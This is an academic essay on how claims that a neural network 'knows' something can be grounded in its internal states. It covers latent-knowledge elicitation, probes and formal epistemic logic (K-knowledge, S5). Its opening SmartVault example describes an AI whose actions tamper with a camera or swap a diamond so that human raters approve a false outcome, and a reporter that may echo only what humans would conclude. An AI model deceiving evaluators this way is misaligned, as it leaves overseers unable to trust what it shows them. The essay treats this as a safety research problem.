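# Grounding Claims About What a Neural Network Knows in Its Internal States

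## What is claimed when a network is said to know something

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training to fit data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Researchers often say that such a network "knows" something that its ordinary output does not reveal. For example, a language model may give a wrong answer while a measurement taken inside it points to the right one, or a system may forecast a result so well that it seems to have worked out the cause. Knowledge attributed to a model in this way is usually called latent knowledge. These attributions are hard to judge because "knows" has several meanings here, which call for different evidence.

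The standard illustration is an imaginary building called the SmartVault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. The SmartVault guards a diamond with sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate unaided, so an AI system operates them. The core of that system is a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate as good.

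Some of those sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video then shows a diamond on its pedestal and everyone approves, though the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues find it natural to say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, because it correctly forecast the outcome of a complicated chain of events. It is hard to see how it could have got the later images right if nothing in it represented the fact that the camera would stop showing the real room.

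That argument infers a particular inner cause from success, but other causes could produce the same success. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because every horse picture in its training data carried a watermark. A predictor could likewise have learned that certain kinds of action tend to precede pictures of a diamond, with nothing inside it that corresponds to a thief or a fake. Christiano and colleagues themselves expect real predictors to be messy and to rely on heuristics in places. Accurate prediction makes the claim of knowledge plausible, but settling it would require evidence from inside the predictor.

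Christiano and colleagues hope to solve this with a reporter, an added component trained to answer questions (is the diamond still there?) from the predictor's internal states. The reporter might give the answers those states imply, or only what a person watching the video would conclude, and telling which it does is a separate problem. Specifying the answers it should give also requires specifying what the predictor knows, and they admit that they have no formal definition of that.

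### The parts of a network

The text that a user gives a language model is called the prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, drawing partly on the vectors at earlier positions in the text. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer recomputes the vectors. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, while the model computes new hidden states for every prompt.

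The model uses the last hidden state at the last position to compute a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. Any information that affects the next-token prediction must reach that last hidden state. Anyone with the weights can read any hidden state, overwrite it, and rerun the rest of the computation to see what changes. No one has this kind of access to a human brain. The same terms apply to the SmartVault's predictor, although it outputs video instead of words.

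### Four things the word can mean

Suppose someone says that the predictor knows about the tampering. They could mean any of the following.

1. Its hidden states carry the information. They differ reliably between cases with tampering and cases without.
2. The information is decodable. Some stated kind of program can tell the two sorts of case apart from the hidden states alone.
3. The predictor uses the information. Alter whatever carries it, and the predicted video changes to match.
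4. The predictor would report the tampering if someone asked and it had a way to answer.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) find, in a review of philosophy, neuroscience and computer science titled *Use and usability*, that all these fields use the word "representation" for the first three of these senses. In the weakest sense, any internal state that depends statistically on something in the world represents it, as a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the older philosophical examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature.

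This sense of knowing is very easy for a network to satisfy. The predictor computes its hidden states from the earlier video and the action sequence, so any information about tampering in those states was already in the input. A printout of the action sequence would also count as knowing about the tampering by this standard.

The layers can put information into a more convenient format. The signals leaving a person's retina contain the identity of the object in view, as Baker and colleagues point out, but a simple decoder could pick it out only after much more processing. Whether a format is convenient depends on the decoder, just as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key. A claim that information is decodable is therefore incomplete until it specifies the class of decoders. An experiment can then refute the claim, although the information may still be present in some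 other form.

A state can also hold relevant, easily decoded information without affecting anything downstream. Evidence that a state is used comes mostly from intervention. For example, neuroscientists think one region of the monkey brain represents motion partly because interfering with it changes the animal's judgments of motion. But showing that a state affects behavior does not settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum mediates its strikes at prey, and they still dispute what the signals there represent.

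A model's answers can fail to reveal information that a classifier can decode from its hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed logically from its premises. Half were valid, and half had been made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time, but a simple classifier reading its hidden states scored the valid conclusion above the invalid one in about 96% of pairs. Villuri and colleagues define "knows" by what such a classifier can predict and "expresses" by what the answers reveal, so by their definitions the model knows which conclusions are valid but does not express it. Someone who reserves "knows" for information that the model uses would want further evidence.

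### Three kinds of criterion

One way to make "know" precise comes from the study of distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages. Engineers say that a sender "knows" its packet has arrived once it receives an acknowledgement. Halpern and Moses (1990) made this usage precise in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Roughly, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the agent's own state would be the same as it is now. This is the interpreted-systems criterion, and *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (2025) still uses it. The criterion doesn't require a sentence-like record inside the machine, but it does require deciding what counts as the agent's state and which situations are possible, and neither is obvious for a neural network.

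Research on latent knowledge more often relies on probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on examples with known answers to read a proposition off hidden states. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes recovered correct answers from models whose outputs were wrong. Some researchers then alter the hidden state and observe the output to test whether the model uses the information that the probe decoded.

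The remaining approach looks only at behaviour. It needs no access to the internals, and it is how people judge one another, but it leaves much about a network undetermined. Budding imagines a classifier that sorts cats from dogs, whose answers may fit a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils equally well. New pictures could separate the two rules, but they would still not identify what inside the network produces the answers. The usual ways of eliciting honest beliefs also don't carry over well to networks. Herrmann and Levinstein note that one can offer a person money for an accurate forecast, whereas a language model cannot receive the payment and may not care about it.

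### Philosophical definitions disagree

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to define knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions to language models and applied them to a small example, whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct knows that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers included that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not. The last two claims together imply that platypuses are not mammals.

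| What knowing a proposition requires | Verdict on the platypus case |
|---|---|
| It is true, and the model believes it, believes all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | Does not know |
| It is true, and the model believes it with a justification | Knows, since its step-by-step explanation was sound |
| It is in the model's store of knowledge | Knows, if being able to state it is enough |
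| It is true, and the model believes it only because of a concern for truth | No settled test |
| The model believes it, and the belief leads to correct, relevant predictions | Knows, since mammals mostly do not lay eggs |

The negative verdict looks harsh, because many people would say that mammals do not lay eggs, meaning that they generally do not, while accepting that the platypus is a mammal that does. Still, the model and its answers are the same in every row, and only the definition changes.

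Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When asked whether current language models know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. The models have changed a lot since 2024, but better models would not resolve a disagreement about definitions. The philosophers mostly rejected the definition based on useful predictions, which Fierro and colleagues consider closest to current practice in the field.

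Christiano and colleagues instead list signs that together make it hard to deny that an AI knows something. The first signs are that the question concerns a plain fact about the world and that the AI understands how people use the words in it. Another is that the fact matters to how well the AI performs its training task. The remaining signs are that some feature of the AI's computation tracks the fact, that this tracking is responsible for the good performance, and that the same feature is at work in the case at hand. This list is closer to something one could look for in a network. But Christiano and colleagues say that they do not know how to test for these signs in an arbitrary case, and that for now "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

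### What a usable definition has to do

A person who claims that a network knows something needs a definition they can apply with the access they have. A developer can read and alter every hidden state, while a customer may see only text. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes this access as a function from the system's internal state to what a supervisor observes. In one setting the supervisor sees only the response, and in a more generous one they also see token probabilities. Different internal states can produce the same response, so a claim about hidden states may be meaningful to a customer who cannot check it.

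The claim must also be falsifiable. "The information is in there somewhere" is barely falsifiable, because after any failed search someone can propose a better decoder. Researchers can make the claim falsifiable by specifying the decoders, the hidden states and the range of cases in advance.

A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. The model that answered YES 1,200 times was right 600 times, but those answers don't show that it knew 600 facts. Philosophers exclude such cases on the grounds that a guess is not a belief, or that it lacks justification, but an experimenter can't tell from either criterion what to measure. A more practical approach is to ask what the network would have computed if the fact had been different.

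Halpern and Moses define knowledge so that an agent can know only what is true, which agrees with ordinary usage. But networks make mistakes, so a usable account needs some way to describe a network that has a fact wrong, whether through a separate notion of belief or a stated error rate. Without one, one can always explain an error away by changing what the network is said to represent. Baker and colleagues discuss people who see faces in electrical outlets. If a brain area responded identically to faces and outlets, one could insist that it never errs because it represents "face or outlet".

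Finally, the definition has to apply clearly to cases like the SmartVault. It can leave borderline questions open, as Christiano and colleagues do with whether a chair replaced piece by piece is still the same chair, but whether the diamond is in the room is not borderline. The predictor, however, may track what occupies each point in space without separately recording where the diamond is, which is why ARC places the core difficulty in mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An adequate definition would make it possible to tell when a pattern in the predictor's internal states amounts to knowing that the diamond is gone. A predictor that has only learned which actions come before a picture of a diamond would not count as knowing whether the diamond is there.

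## The definition of knowledge used for distributed systems

When an engineer says that a sender "knows" its packet has arrived, that claim justifies letting the sender discard its copy. Formal proofs about protocols traditionally avoided mentioning knowledge, as Halpern and Moses complained, and relied on combinatorial arguments that were hard to follow. They proposed the interpreted-systems definition, which defines knowledge using only the states a system can be in, without reference to psychology.

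### From states to knowledge

Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, works through a small standard example in which a sender has one bit to pass to a receiver over a channel that sometimes loses messages but never alters them. The sender transmits the bit repeatedly until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver waits for the bit and then sends acknowledgements forever.

An agent is any component, however simple, whose knowledge someone wants to assess. In *Reasoning About Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) find it useful to ascribe knowledge even to wires. An agent's local state is the part of the system's state that belongs to that agent. The sender has four possible local states, since it holds a 0 or a 1 and either has or lacks an acknowledgement. The receiver has three, since it holds a 0, a 1, or no bit yet.

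A global state consists of the local state of every agent at a given moment, plus the state of the environment, which covers whatever belongs to no agent, such as messages in transit. Sergot leaves the environment out of this example, so a global state is a pair containing the sender's local state and the receiver's. Twelve pairs are conceivable, but only six can occur. If the bit is 0, the receiver may have nothing yet, it may have the 0 while the sender lacks an acknowledgement, or it may have the 0 and the sender may have the acknowledgement. The same three possibilities exist for a 1. The sender never holds a 0 while the receiver holds a 1, because the channel does not alter messages.

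A run is one complete way the system could develop over time. Formally, it is a function r that assigns a global state to each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, the first message might get through in one run, while the channel loses ten in a row in another. A point is a pair (r, m), which refers to moment m of run r. Halpern and Moses identify a system with the set of all its possible runs. The runs in this set determine whether messages can go missing and how far two clocks can drift apart.

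The analyst also needs a rule that determines which basic propositions, such as "the bit is 0", are true at each point. In *Semantics for Knowledge and Time*, van der Meyden writes this rule as a function π that assigns 1 or 0 to every proposition in every global state. A set of runs R together with such a rule is called an interpreted system, (R, π). Because the analyst supplies the rule, no agent has to contain a symbol for the proposition.

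Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. The definition of knowledge then takes one line, with Kᵢp short for "agent i knows p":

> Kᵢp is true at the point (r, m) if and only if p is true at every point (r′, m′) of the system at which agent i has the same local state as at (r, m).

The term K-knowledge, after the symbol, keeps this sense apart from the others.

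Suppose the bit is 0 and the receiver has it. The receiver is in this local state in two of the six global states, and the bit is 0 in both, so the receiver K-knows that the bit is 0. Before any acknowledgement arrives, the sender's local state is the same whether or not its message got through, so the sender does not K-know that the receiver has the bit, even when the receiver does. Once an acknowledgement arrives, the sender K-knows that the receiver has the bit. Since p can itself be a statement about knowledge, the sender also K-knows that the receiver K-knows that the bit is 0. The receiver never K-knows that its acknowledgement arrived, because its local state is the same either way.

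If the channel could turn a 1 into a 0, the system would have another possible global state, in which the sender holds a 1 and the receiver holds a 0. A receiver holding a 0 would then no longer K-know the sender's bit, although nothing inside the receiver had changed. K-knowledge depends on both an agent's state and everything the system could have done, so inspecting the agent's state alone cannot establish it.

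### A network that counts ones

The definition applies unchanged to a neural network. For example, a network might read three bits and keep only the number of ones, so that this count is its entire local state. Each of the eight possible inputs gives one run. The points to compare are the eight moments, one per run, when the network has just finished counting.

| Count | Inputs with that count | Parity of the count | First bit of each input |
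|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | even | 0 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | odd | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | even | 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 111 | odd | 1 |

The network cannot distinguish inputs in the same row. The parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) is the same throughout each row, so the network K-knows the parity for all 8 inputs. The first bit varies within the two middle rows, so the network K-knows it for only 2 of the 8 inputs, 000 and 111.

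On input 100, this network does not K-know that the first bit is 1. The input 010 is enough to show this, because its count is also one but its first bit is 0. This argument uses Sergot's negative form of the definition, in which an agent fails to know p exactly when p is false in some global state indistinguishable from the actual one. The same two inputs show that the network does not K-know the value of the first bit on any of the three inputs with a count of one.

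A refutation of this kind is much stronger than a failed attempt to decode the first bit, because any decoder that reads only the count receives the same number for 100 as for 010. A deterministic decoder must therefore get the first bit wrong for one of them, and a decoder that answers at random can't be reliably right about both. More training data or a larger decoder would not help.

A claim of K-knowledge is harder to support than to refute, because the fact said to be known must hold at every indistinguishable point. With eight inputs, one can check them all by hand. For a network with a vast number of possible inputs, failing to find a counterexample is only evidence, not proof, that none exists.

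The example also shows how the definition handles lucky guesses. A program that answers 0 for counts of zero and one, and 1 for counts of two and three, gets the first bit right on six of the eight inputs. It correctly answers 0 on 010, but it also answers 0 on 100, where 0 is wrong. The correct answer on 010 is therefore not K-knowledge, regardless of whether the program was guessing or had a justification.

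### The logic S5

Several general laws follow from the definition. The proofs are short, and *Reasoning About Knowledge* gives them in full.

If an agent K-knows p, then p is true (Kᵢp → p). This is because p must hold at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the present one, and these include the present point itself. Philosophers commonly treat this property as the main difference between knowledge and belief.

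An agent also K-knows whatever follows from what it K-knows: (Kᵢp ∧ Kᵢ(p → q)) → Kᵢq. If p and p → q are both true at every indistinguishable point, then q is too. The three-bit network, given 101, K-knows that exactly two bits are ones, and therefore that the parity is even. Under this definition, an agent K-knows such consequences no matter how hard they are to compute.

A related rule is that if p is true at every point of the system, every agent K-knows p at every point. Halpern and Moses give the extreme example of an agent with only one possible local state. This agent has no information about what is happening, yet it K-knows every fact that holds throughout the system. Similarly, a loose wire in the three-bit network K-knows that the input contains no more than three ones. Some K-knowledge is therefore trivial, and saying that an agent K-knows p is informative about the agent only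 if p is false somewhere in the system.

The remaining laws concern knowledge about knowledge. If an agent K-knows p, then it K-knows that it does (Kᵢp → KᵢKᵢp). If it does not K-know p, then it K-knows that it does not (¬Kᵢp → Kᵢ¬Kᵢp). Both hold because indistinguishability sorts the points into separate groups, like the rows of the table, and an agent K-knows p at a point exactly when p is true at every point in that point's group. Whether the agent K-knows p is therefore the same throughout the group, so the agent K-knows whether it K-knows p.

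By these laws, the three-bit network, given 100, K-knows that it does not K-know the first bit. This means only that on every input with a count of one, the count does not determine the first bit. The network holds just that one number and does not reflect on its own ignorance.

Logicians call this set of laws S5. Philosophers have argued against it as an account of human knowledge, particularly against the last law, since people are often unaware of what they don't know. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) point out in *What Can Machines Know?* that these objections have little force against K-knowledge, because it concerns the information a state carries, not anyone's reasoning. They also note that S5 is complete for unrestricted systems, meaning that any formula built from these ingredients that is true at every point of every such system can be proved from the laws of S5.

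### Correlation in place of stored sentences

A second group of researchers reached the same definition from robotics. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) describes the view then current in AI, that a machine knows a fact if its state encodes the fact as a sentence of some formal language, or if rules of logic can derive such a sentence from others it encodes. Rosenschein contrasted this with the situated automata approach, which concerns how a machine's state relates to the state of its surroundings over time. This approach still uses logic, but as the analyst's language for describing the machine. Halpern and Moses credit Rosenschein and the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork with independently suggesting particular definitions of this kind to them.

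Defining knowledge by correlation had a practical motive. A robot has to respond continuously to its surroundings, and deriving facts from a large store of formulas while keeping that store up to date was often too slow. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Provable Epistemic Properties*, showed that under this definition a machine can satisfy all the laws of S5 without storing a single formula. They applied the definition to digital circuits, treating the components, from individual gates upward, as agents.

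A later definition concerns a location in a machine, such as a register that holds a number. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) includes a paper by Rosenschein that defines a location as having the information that p if p is true whenever the location has its present value, in any possible world. This is K-knowledge with the location as the agent. Rosenschein stresses that the location does not need to encode a formula for p, since any value systematically correlated with p will do.

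One of Rosenschein's examples is a register that stores a lower bound on Fred's age. If the designers built the machine so that the number in the register is never higher than Fred's age, and people can vote from the age of 18 in all the worlds under consideration, then a register holding 19 carries the information that Fred can vote. This is true even if the machine contains nothing about voting. The same number in a different register could carry different information, or none.

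A neural network's hidden states are lists of numbers rather than sentences, so a definition based on correlation can at least be applied to them. The definition requires a much stricter correlation than the loose dependence by which a heart rate represents excitement. If a register held 19 even once when Fred was 17, it would never carry the information that Fred can vote, even when he can.

Information in different locations can also be pooled, so a whole network can know something that no part of it knows alone. Halpern and Moses say that a group of agents has distributed knowledge of p if p is true at every point that no member of the group can distinguish from the present one. Suppose the three-bit network has a second unit, which holds the number of ones among the last two bits. That unit alone never K-knows the first bit, and the original count K-knows it on only two inputs. Together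 they K-know it on all eight, since subtracting the second unit's count from the original gives the first bit.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi describe this notion of knowledge as external. A designer uses it to reason about the system, and a component of the system generally cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. Sergot calls it a bird's eye notion, which an outside observer attributes to the agent.

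The reason is that K-knowledge depends on points other than the present one. Given 101, the three-bit network holds the number two. This number implies that the parity is even, but no part of the network has computed the parity or outputs the word "even". A designer could add a component that converts counts into parities, which would let the network answer, but its count K-knew the parity before the component was added.

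People can be in the same position. *Reasoning About Knowledge* illustrates this with a puzzle about children who may have mud on their foreheads and can each see every forehead but their own. In the simplest case, there are two children, only one of them is muddy, and their father announces that at least one is. The muddy child sees that the other child's forehead is clean, which together with the announcement implies that their own is muddy. A child who failed to put the two facts together would still K-know this, but would not say "yes" when the father asked whether they knew.

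If the SmartVault's predictor K-knows that someone has tampered with the camera, this means only that it is in a state that never occurs without tampering. It does not imply that a practical program could decode the fact, that the predictor uses it to make its video, or that a reporter attached to the predictor would mention it. K-knowledge is an exact version of the weakest of the four senses of "know" that people may have in mind, in which a system knows something if its states carry the information.

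If a predictor lacks K-knowledge of some fact, that also limits anything that relies only on its local state. When that state is exactly the same in a case with tampering and a case without, no decoder can use it to tell the two cases apart, no downstream component that depends only on it can treat them differently, and no reporter reading it can answer correctly in both. Halpern and Moses use their definition similarly to prove limits on protocols. They credit each processor with knowing everything that follows from its complete history, so if even that knowledge is not enough for some action, the processors cannot perform it.

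The definition sets an upper limit on what anyone can extract from a state, regardless of their skill. This makes it more useful for ruling out claims than for establishing the richer ones that people usually care about. A negative result applies only to the chosen local state, since the missing information may be present elsewhere in the network.

### How the system limits what its parts can know

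S5 describes the laws that hold in every system. Particular systems can obey further laws, and Fagin, Halpern and Vardi showed that these depend on seemingly innocent assumptions. In their example, which S5 permits, a robot named Alice does not know whether it is raining in San Francisco. She does know that if it is raining, another robot, Bob, knows that it is raining, and that if it is dry, Bob does not know that it is dry.

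Suppose that each robot first observes the weather, that they then only exchange honest messages, and that neither forgets anything. Alice's state of knowledge is then impossible. If p were false, neither robot would know that it was. Bob could truthfully tell Alice "I don't know p", and Alice, who knows that Bob would know p if it were true, would conclude that p is false. The two would have discovered the weather just by talking, although neither knew anything about it beforehand. That cannot happen, so p must be true. The same argument works at every point that Alice cannot distinguish from this one, so Alice knows p, which contradicts the starting assumption.

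The argument fails if Bob can forget. Suppose Alice knows that Bob would never forget that it is raining but might forget that it is dry. It is raining, and Bob knows it. Bob tells Alice that he knows whether it is raining, and then that he does not know that it is dry. Alice can conclude only that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob has forgotten. This state of knowledge was impossible when Bob could not forget.

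The argument also fails if p affects communication. Let p be the fact that the line between the robots is working, and suppose that Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it. Bob then knows that the line works, but Alice does not. She knows that if the line were down, Bob could not tell, because a dead line and a silent Alice would look the same to him. But Bob's message "I don't know p" could not reach her if p were false, so she can't use it to work out whether p is true.

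Fagin, Halpern and Vardi generalized these cases under three assumptions. Agents never forget, their initial states come from independent observations of an unchanging environment, and the environment does not influence what happens afterward. When all three hold, some states of knowledge that S5 permits are unattainable, and knowledge obeys an additional law. If the agents' pooled information rules out some state of the environment, at least one agent's own information also rules it out. Dropping any one assumption makes every state of knowledge that S5 permits attainable in some system.

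The assumption that agents never forget is the least realistic one for machines. An agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory, so Fagin, Halpern and Vardi treat a machine with finitely many states as the typical example of an agent that forgets. Whether an agent forgets also depends on what the analyst counts as its state. Halpern and Moses consider basing knowledge on an agent's complete history, so that it always K-knows what it once K-knew. They also consider using only its current local state, in which case the agent can't distinguish between different pasts that lead to the same state.

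If the three-bit network reads its bits one at a time, its local state could consist of how many bits it has read and how many of them were ones. After one bit, it K-knows the first bit on all eight inputs. After two bits, it K-knows the first bit on only four, because a count of one could have come from 01 or 10. After three bits, it K-knows the first bit only on 000 and 111. If the local state were instead the complete history, the network would K-know the first bit at all three stages. Anyone who says that this network knows its first bit therefore has to specify both the moment and what counts as its state.

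## Choosing the network's state and the set of possible runs

An analyst must choose a local state (the part of the network that counts as the agent) and a run set (the situations that count as possible) before applying the interpreted-systems definition of knowledge to a trained network. The designers of a communication protocol decide what each processor stores and what the channel can do to a message, so an engineer analysing the protocol usually knows both. Nobody makes these decisions when a network is trained, and different reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions about what the same network knows.

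### Candidates for the local state

Even the three-bit network, which counts the ones in its input, has several candidates for its state. Suppose it also has an output that turns the count into "odd" or "even", and that all eight inputs are possible.

| Local state | Inputs on which it K-knows the parity | Inputs on which it K-knows the first bit |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed wiring | none | none |
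| The three bits and everything computed from them | all 8 | all 8 |
| The count | all 8 | 000 and 111 |
| The odd-or-even output | all 8 | none |

The lower rows follow a general rule. If a program could compute state B from state A, then B K-knows nothing that A does not, because any two points with the same A also have the same B. In a language model with fixed weights, K-knowledge can therefore shrink but not grow, layer by layer, from the prompt to the output scores.

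The weights are the same for every prompt, so if the runs differ only in their prompts, the weights K-know only what is true in every run, as the fixed wiring does. The weights are a more interesting choice of state when the runs also differ in how the network was trained.

Defining the network's state as all the hidden states so far goes to the other extreme. These include the token vectors, which amounts to including the prompt, so the state K-knows everything the prompt determines. If the prompt contains a 600-digit number, the state K-knows that number's prime factors, even if the model cannot find them.

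Most probing experiments use a single hidden state. What that state K-knows depends on its layer and position, and can't depend on words that come later in the text. The state still K-knows more than one might expect, because distinct prompts nearly always give distinct hidden states.

The local state could also be the output scores, or only the chosen words. If it is only the chosen words, the model that Villuri and colleagues tested never K-knows that a conclusion is valid, because it always answered YES. Someone who counts the output scores as the state could reach a different verdict.

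The local state can be smaller than a whole layer. *Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) suggests that one could ascribe beliefs to any part of a computation. For example, if part of a program arranges data in memory, one could ascribe to that part beliefs about how the program will use the data. The choice of state should depend on the purpose of the claim. A limit on what a reporter could output should use exactly the states that the reporter reads. A claim about what could influence the model's next word should use the last hidden state, because all such influence passes through it.

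### Which runs count as possible

If the three-bit network can receive only the inputs 000, 001, 011 and 111, the possible counts are 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and the first bit is 1 only when the count is 3. The network therefore K-knows the first bit in all four cases, compared with only two of eight on the full set of inputs. The network is unchanged, but the restriction removed 010, 100, 101 and 110, which supplied all the counterexamples.

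An experimenter who tested only the four remaining inputs would find that a decoder that answers 1 when the count is 3 and 0 otherwise is always right, although it is right on only five of all eight inputs. Budding's horse classifier is a similar case. If every horse picture has a watermark and no other picture does, a state that records only the watermark K-knows that the picture shows a horse.

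Removing runs cannot destroy K-knowledge of a plain fact about the world, because it only removes possible counterexamples. A claim based on a small run set is therefore easier to satisfy and less informative. This is a serious problem if the run set contains only the test prompts. If each prompt produces a different local state, the network K-knows every fact about every prompt, whatever it computes.

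Allowing all prompts causes the opposite problem, because people can type false statements. If the run set pairs every possible text with every possible state of the world, the network K-knows only those facts about the world that are true in every run. The receiver in the bit-transmission example lost its knowledge in the same way once the channel could turn a 1 into a 0. The network may still K-know facts about the text itself, such as whether a conclusion follows from the stated premises. But to support a claim that the network K-knows something about the diamond in the SmartVault, the analyst has to specify which camera footage could occur in which circumstances.

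A set limited to the prompts likely to occur in use is closer to what most people have in mind. But the definition doesn't account for likelihood, so a single counterexample in the set defeats a claim. Someone must therefore decide which runs are too unlikely to include, and revise that decision when people start using the model differently. It can also make sense to assess different conditions separately. Christiano, for example, considers a system that answers differently in Spanish and English, to which one could ascribe two sets of beliefs.

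Research on robustness uses a very narrow set of inputs. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, give the example of a car with two networks that receive the same dashcam picture. One detects red lights and cars ahead, and the other chooses whether to brake or accelerate. Their method bounds the probability that the car obeys rules such as braking at a red light, for every picture within a small distance of a given one.

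Such a robustness result does not establish knowledge that the light is red. The pictures are so similar that the light is red in all of them, and if the run set contained only those pictures, every agent would K-know that it is red. Robustness requires the answer to stay the same when the relevant facts stay the same, so a program that always brakes is perfectly robust at every red light. K-knowledge instead requires the state to differ when the fact differs.

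### Facts that never vary

If the possible runs differ only in their prompts, they all take place in the actual world, where Paris is the capital of France. That fact is then true at every point, so everything K-knows it, including a stone and an untrained network with random weights.

Switching to a proposition that varies with the prompt, such as "the city named in the prompt is the capital of France", doesn't help much. Each city is the capital either in all of these runs or in none of them. Any state that identifies the named city therefore K-knows whether the proposition is true, even if that state is only the word "Lyon" written on a slip of paper.

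A better repair starts the run earlier. People live in a world and write texts about it, training turns those texts into weights, and only then does a prompt arrive. The run set includes worlds in which the capital is Lyon and the texts say so. Fagin and colleagues already had the notation for this in 1986, since they let an agent's initial state depend on its environment. They wrote L(i, e) for the set of states in which agent i might start if the environment is e. Here e is a way the world could have been, and L(network, e) contains all the weights that training could produce from the texts of that world. It is a set because training involves random choices. Then:

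The weights w K-know that Paris is the capital if and only if Paris is the capital in every world e for which w belongs to L(network, e).

The stone fails this test because it could be in the same state whether the capital was Paris or Lyon. A trained network passes if it could not have ended up with exactly the same weights in any world with a different capital.

The analyst still has to decide how the texts vary with the world. If the set of runs includes a world where the capital is Lyon but every text says Paris, the weights don't K-know the capital. If the worlds also differ in where the embassies and ministries are, the weights could K-know the capital even if no text names it. The model of Fagin and colleagues keeps the environment fixed throughout a run, which suits a fact that doesn't change after training. If France moves its capital after training in some runs, the weights K-know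 only what the capital was during training.

Using the weights as the local state also makes K-knowledge very easy to attain. Changing one sentence of the training text will usually change some weights slightly, so the weights may K-know a fact that appeared once and that the model can never state. An alternative is to use the hidden state at the end of a prompt such as "The capital of France is". K-knowledge then covers what the network has drawn on for that prompt, rather than everything training left in the weights. If the local state includes both the weights and the hidden state, the network K-knows the capital of France even while processing a prompt about horses.

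### Experiments with invented people

Nobody can train a large model on texts from a world where France is governed from Lyon, but researchers can train small models on invented facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random. The employer determined the city where the person worked. They used sentence templates to write a six-sentence biography of each person, then trained small language models from scratch on the biographies.

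Employers were assigned at random, so a person's name gave no clue to the employer except through the training text. Each person therefore provides a separate test of a fact that could easily have been different. After this first stage, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models to answer questions about half the people, then asked them about the other half.

A model trained on a single fixed biography of each person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly. When the training text contained five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy was 96.6%. A model more than five times larger also failed after 1,350 passes through the single biographies.

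To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and used nearly linear probes to predict each fact from the last layer's hidden states at several positions. In the single-biography model, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the position immediately before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. In the model trained on varied texts, the probes were nearly perfect from the first position tested, before the biography had stated any of the facts.

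Both models must have stored the employers in their weights, since both could recite them. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the single-biography model had tied the employer to the facts that always preceded it, learning something like "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". That rule doesn't help when a question gives only the name. So whether this model knows where someone works depends on the local state. The weights and the hidden state late in the biography both carry the employer, but the probe found almost no sign of it in the hidden state just after the name.

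Like any failed attempt at decoding, that last finding does not prove that the early hidden state lacks K-knowledge. Proving this would require two possible training histories that give the same person different employers but lead to exactly the same hidden state.

What a network can answer depends on how it was trained as well as on the facts in the text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, a model trained on only one biography per person answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. In another experiment, giving some people several varied biographies considerably raised accuracy for the others, who still had only one each. The set of possible runs for such claims therefore has to specify the training method and the rest of the training text.

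A network can K-know every fact about a population only if its weights come out different for every possible draw of those facts. If the weights can hold only n bits of information about the facts, they can distinguish at most 2ⁿ draws, so the network cannot K-know every fact when more draws than that are possible. In a later part of the same series, on storage capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter (each adjustable number in the network).

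That would give the 124-million-parameter model in the first experiments a capacity of about 250 million bits. Excluding names, the facts about each invented person come to roughly 50 bits, or about 5 million bits for all 100,000 people. The single-biography model therefore had more than enough capacity to store the facts it failed to output.

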